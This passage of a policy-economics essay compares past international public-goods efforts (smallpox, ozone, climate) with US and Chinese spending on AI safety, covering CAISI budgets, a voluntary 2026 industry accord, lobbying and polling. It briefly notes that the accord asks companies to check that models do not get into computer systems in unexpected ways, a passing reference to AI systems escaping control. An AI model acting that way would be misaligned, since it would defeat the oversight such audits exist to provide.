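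Estimates of the American contribution to smallpox eradication are usually around $30 million, or about a tenth of the total cost. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The two superpowers both had large stakes, and both contributed during the Cold War without waiting for the other to do everything. Yet raising the money was harder than the benefits would suggest. In 1966 the world's health ministers approved the campaign's budget by only two votes, partly because an earlier campaign against malaria had gone badly and many delegates doubted that eradication was possible.

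American money alone could not have eradicated smallpox, because the disease had to disappear from every country. That made eradication a weakest-link good, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. AI safety measures that work only if every capable developer adopts them would also be weakest-link goods. But the countries where smallpox remained had their own strong reasons to cooperate. India, for instance, received about half of the world's total savings from eradication. An AI company that adopts a costly safety measure, by contrast, mostly protects other people and may lose business to its competitors.

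The threat and the remedy were also much clearer than they are for AI. Doctors could count smallpox cases, and they had used vaccination since the 1790s. The United States could stop routine vaccination and see the savings in its budget, whereas a successful AI safety program would cost taxpayers money without producing a visible change. The expected benefit of smallpox eradication to the United States was 17 times the program's cost, but the American government covered only about a tenth of that cost. A government is unlikely to respond more strongly to a similar ratio for AI, because every input to the estimate is disputed.

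### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for a treaty, as did a few other countries.

The United States later led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that began to phase out CFCs. The EPA's 1988 analysis of the treaty compared it with the same cuts by the United States alone, counting only costs and benefits to Americans:

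| | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | National ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 65 |
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |

Most of the benefit was fewer deaths from skin cancer. Americans were about 5 percent of the world's population but probably received a larger share of the benefit, because light-skinned people are much more likely to get the disease.

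On these figures, the United States stood to gain far more than enough to justify acting alone. The analysis looked well over a century ahead, however, so many of the people it counted were not yet born. A government that counted only living citizens would have seen a smaller benefit. But even if those citizens received only a twentieth of the total, the national benefit of acting alone would still have been more than three times the cost.

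The gap between the two rows also explains why the United States wanted a treaty even though acting alone would have been worth the cost. Cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans and cost them nothing. A treaty also protected American chemical companies from foreign competitors that could have kept selling CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made free riding costly. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to comply, and every country eventually joined.

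The ozone case is in some ways the most hopeful precedent for AI, because governments reached an agreement in similar circumstances, including similar uncertainty. They signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, which researchers had reported only two years earlier. The harm came from private companies' products, and the government that led the effort was home to some of the largest producers.

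The costs of restricting AI differ from those of phasing out CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and companies such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The $21 billion cost was a minor expense for the United States when spread over the decades the analysis covered. Companies that slow down or give up an advanced AI system lose a product they expect to use in every industry, and no substitute offers the same capabilities without the risk. A requirement that developers use some inexpensive safety technique would be much more like the CFC phase-out, and a large developer that already used the technique might want its government to impose it on everyone else.

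### Climate change

Large countries have acted much less decisively on climate change, even though they suffer much of the damage themselves. Zeckhauser predicted that the cuts pledged for the 2015 Paris Agreement would be far too small, and noted that countries had chosen starting points that suited them. The United States promised emissions 26 to 28 percent below those of 2005, when its emissions were high. China promised only that its emissions would peak by 2030. Russia offered emissions 25 to 30 percent below those of 1990, a cut that the collapse of its economy had already achieved. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

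Part of the explanation is that Olson's rule leads to a different result here. In Agarwala and Tol's main estimate, a tonne of carbon does $1.29 of damage to Americans, so the United States alone would gain only from cuts that cost less than that, which rules out almost all of them. Other estimates are far higher. In 2023 the EPA put the worldwide damage at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If the American share is still 19 percent, the United States would gain from cuts costing up to $36 a tonne. That would justify a good deal of action, but not an end to fossil fuels. A large country can therefore fail to stop climate change without acting against its own interest.

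Ozone and climate policy both dealt with invisible gases that do damage over decades, and a treaty was desirable for each. The main difference was that replacing CFCs was cheap, whereas cutting carbon emissions deeply means replacing much of a country's energy system. The first $10 billion of AI safety research resembles the ozone case, with a small cost and a potentially high ratio of national benefit to cost. A long halt in AI development would be closer to climate policy, because the country that stopped would give up a lot and its rivals could carry on.

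Zeckhauser's explanation, the second, is that unequal countries find it hard to agree on what each should do. He imagines four farmers who each graze four sheep on a common that can feed only twelve. The solution is obvious, and each gives up one sheep. In his next example, one farmer has three sheep, another has six, a third has a few large sheep of a new breed, and the fourth has an elephant. Together the animals eat 200 units of grass a day, but the common grows only 140. The farmer with three sheep says that he already uses less than a quarter of what the common can supply. The farmer with six says that the first farmer has been grazing there the longest. The owner of the new breed says that his sheep produce more value, and the elephant's owner says the same of his elephant. Nobody gives way, and the common is ruined.

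The United States and China disagree about climate in much the same way. The United States emits far more per person and China far more per dollar of income, so each can defend a rule that demands less of itself. They could make similar arguments about AI. China would pay four times as much as the United States if they split the cost of a safety program in proportion to population, but the United States would pay 1.6 times as much as China if they split it in proportion to output. If either country could afford the program alone, they could start work before settling how to split the cost. They could not do this with limits on AI development, because neither would want to stop before knowing how much the other was giving up.

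## What the United States and China spend compared with their own stake

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American agency for testing advanced AI, had a budget of about $11 million in fiscal year 2026, or 3 cents per American. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and checks whether companies' models have dangerous capabilities. Ten years at this rate would cost $110 million, about 1 percent of the cost of the $10 billion program. The United States would probably gain on net from that program even if it paid for it alone.

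### What the American figure includes

The $11 million comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, in which the agency asks Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. Other official figures differ slightly. Congress's instructions for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allowed CAISI "up to $10,000,000", and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2027 request at $28 million.

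NIST received $56 million for all its AI work in 2026, including CAISI. Much of this pays for standards and measurements that any business using AI might need, so $56 million overstates what NIST spends on severe risk.

Even CAISI works on more than catastrophes. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests of whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. The other $5 million would pay for evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST also wants CAISI to analyze Chinese models and help American AI sell abroad.

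These totals leave out classified programs and several other agencies. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI, in a program that private donors helped fund. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has paid for work on AI systems that an enemy can't easily fool. Such work makes weapons and software more reliable and might also help prevent a catastrophe, so it is hard to say how much of it to count.

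The omissions would have to be very large to close the gap. If they came to $500 million a year, adding all of NIST's spending on AI would bring the total to $556 million, a little over half the annual cost of a $10 billion program.

The table compares the published figures with the $10 billion program and with what each country would do best to spend in the earlier example with logarithmic returns ($32 billion for the United States and $17 billion for China, at an income elasticity of 1). The table shows these larger sums spread over ten years.

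| | Per year | Per citizen | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | $0.03 | $0.35 |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | $27 million | $0.08 | $0.87 |
| All NIST work on AI, 2026 | $56 million | $0.16 | $1.81 |
| $10 billion program, United States pays | $1 billion | $2.87 | $32 |
| Best for the United States in the example | $3.2 billion | $9.17 | $103 |
| $10 billion program, China pays | $1 billion | $0.71 | $53 |
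| Best for China in the example | $1.7 billion | $1.20 | $89 |

CAISI is easily worth its present cost. On the cautious inputs, spending $110 million on it over a decade breaks even if it has a 1 in 6 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. It is unclear why the United States doesn't spend more, since in the logarithmic example Americans would get back about $4 from the next dollar.

But that example counts spending from all sources, including AI companies' safety research. If companies worldwide spent more than $32 billion over the decade on work that lowered the risk of catastrophe, the American government would have no reason to add to it. Companies rarely report this spending separately, and some of it mainly makes their products more useful. The government may be free riding on its own companies to some extent, so the true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests.

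More money would also take time to use. NIST received $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38 million of it. It plans to pay its new AI research scientists about $144,000 to $169,000, far less than the leading companies offer. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

Some members of Congress want a much larger budget for CAISI. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Later that month, a House committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorizing money only permits Congress to provide it, and Congress has yet to settle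 the 2027 budget. The current stopgap law expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Even $100 million a year would be a tenth of the cost of the $10 billion program.

### China's spending

The table has no row for actual Chinese spending because there is no reliable total. The missing row doesn't mean that China spends little.

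China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so its members' safety work is mixed in with their other research. The National Natural Science Foundation of China also funds AI research, some of it on safety.

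China's spending is also hard to measure because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A budget for AI *anquan* could therefore include protection against hackers or control of political content. Counting all of it would greatly overstate China's spending on catastrophic risk, just as counting every American cybersecurity program would overstate US spending.

China would have to spend about $45 million a year to match CAISI's 2026 budget per person, or about $7 million a year to match it as a share of GDP. Either amount would be a small fraction of the $1.7 billion a year in the example.

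### Rules that cost the government little

A government can also lower the risk by making companies more careful, and most of the cost then falls on the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is a one-page voluntary pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

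On December 3 the companies agreed to dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the main ones:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

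If each company spent $20 million a year on its team and auditor, the total would be $120 million, about 11 times CAISI's budget, and none of it would appear in the federal accounts. Public spending is therefore a poor measure of how much safety a government supplies, although a full cost-benefit analysis would also count the companies' costs.

The benefit could be large even if the Accord works badly. Under the earlier assumptions, the risk is 1 percent over a decade, and 72 percent of it arises in the United States. If the Accord removed one hundredth of the part arising in the United States, it would save about 25,000 American lives in expectation, worth some $360 billion.

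Whether it will do even that is hard to judge. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the government can't penalize them for breaking a voluntary pact. The companies agreed to the deadlines before anyone had fully defined the "critical areas" they will monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". The Accord does mention possible future "laws or regulations", and companies that expect a law if they fail have a reason to take the audits seriously.

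China's AI rules are compulsory but mostly serve purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A government framework from September 2025 discusses losing control of AI systems, but it is not binding. If China's leaders wanted to, they could use the security assessment to block products that pose a catastrophic risk, but it would not catch a system that caused harm inside the company before release.

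### Do officials doubt that the money would help?

American officials may disagree with the estimates that favor spending more. In the logarithmic example, the first dollar returns $4.20 to Americans, so an official who thought safety work was less than a quarter as effective as the example assumes would spend nothing. People who study AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of four.

NIST's reasons for CAISI's increase fit this explanation. They are mainly faster innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and "dominance over foreign competitors", along with threats to national security. In July 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a pledge about 450 times CAISI's annual budget. The administration evidently has money for AI and expects more benefit from using AI in science than from testing it.

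Other evidence suggests that officials do value the tests. NIST's 2027 request would cut the agency's total budget by more than half, yet it proposes to expand AI, the only laboratory program to grow. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". If he meant it, even this administration would choose a larger budget than the present one. But he was answering a congressman who had written a bill to strengthen CAISI, and his answer did not commit the White House to anything.

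### Short terms in office

A president with two years left in office has little to gain from a program that reduces risk over a decade. Suppose the $10 billion program would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, spread evenly over ten years. If the president counted only the remaining two years in office, the American benefit-cost ratio would fall from 6.9 to about 1.4. Research that took three years to produce results would have no benefit by that measure.

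Voters could correct this by rewarding leaders who prepare for disasters, but they don't seem to. In a 2009 study of American election results and federal disaster spending, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. An AI catastrophe would leave few voters to reward relief, so the incentive to prepare is even weaker for AI.

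China is a partial test of this explanation. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012. If short terms were the main cause of low spending, China should spend more relative to its stake than the United States does. Nobody can tell whether it does, because there is no total for China's spending.

### Who lobbies, and who doesn't

Safety rules impose costs on a handful of companies, each with enough at stake to lobby for itself. Each citizen has much less at stake. The $10 billion program in the last example would be worth about $198 to each American and cost each about $29 in taxes, for a net gain of $169. Ten hours spent campaigning for it would probably be worth more than that to the campaigner, even if the campaign were certain to succeed. Americans would together gain a net $59 billion, but by Olson's reasoning about latent groups, hardly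 any of them will lobby for the program.

In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favor light regulation. It started with more than $100 million, about nine times CAISI's annual budget. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

Lobbying helps explain why the Accord is voluntary. It explains less about research budgets, because a grant to study AI safety costs the companies nothing and may give them useful results. Software companies and their trade associations have urged Congress to increase NIST's AI funding. A government that wanted to please the industry would avoid strict rules and fund plenty of research, but the United States has only avoided strict rules.

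Low public concern doesn't explain the gap either. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but Roussel and colleagues report a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

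Agreeing with a pollster is easy, and none of these questions involved a sacrifice people would notice. A voter can want strict rules for AI and still choose a candidate on the cost of living. The polls show that a politician who spent $3 more per American on AI safety would face little public resistance, so the lack of pressure from voters matters more than any active opposition.

### Free riding on China, or politics at home?

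A country can free ride only if another country pays, or at least might. In the logarithmic example, the United States would spend nothing only if others already spent $32 billion, and no country is known to spend close to that much. The United States and China could each be waiting for the other to pay, but in the earlier calculation, there was only a 3 percent chance that both would wait if the cost was $10 billion.

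American behavior doesn't look much like waiting, either. The government obtained the Accord from its own companies, without any matching Chinese promise, after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such work as he announced the Accord. A free rider might also refuse to cooperate, to avoid paying a share. But a government hoping that China would pay for safety would probably encourage Chinese efforts, and the official case for CAISI treats China almost entirely as a competitor.

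Dangers that threaten only one country can help separate the two explanations. A country keeps almost all the benefit of preparing for its own floods and hurricanes, so free riding on other states can't explain the neglect that Healy and Malhotra found. But the agency that protects American networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks had a budget of about $3 billion in 2024, more than 250 times CAISI's. That would fit free riding, since foreigners get little of this protection. However, cyberattacks also happen every day, so officials have much better evidence that the money is needed.

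Future events could provide sharper tests. Suppose China announced a $1 billion-a-year safety program and published all the results. If Congress then dropped plans to expand CAISI because China was already paying for the work, that would be free riding. If Congress raised CAISI's budget to keep up, rivalry would be the better explanation. If Congress didn't change its plans, that would point to domestic causes.

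China could also offer to match every dollar the United States spends and otherwise spend nothing. The United States could then no longer hope to benefit from Chinese research without paying for its own, and each American dollar would fund twice as much research. If the American government was holding back mainly in the hope of free riding, it should accept. If it doubted the research would work, or expected no electoral gain from it, it could still decline, though the better terms might persuade it if its doubts were mild.

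Domestic causes currently explain low US spending on AI safety better than free-riding on China does. The evidence points especially to doubt about what the money would achieve and the lack of any reward for spending it. If these are the main causes, the United States would spend too little even if it were the only country in the world. The most direct evidence would be an official estimate of what a program is worth to Americans. If officials found that it was worth more than it cost but refused to fund it because China might pay, free-riding would clearly be the cause.
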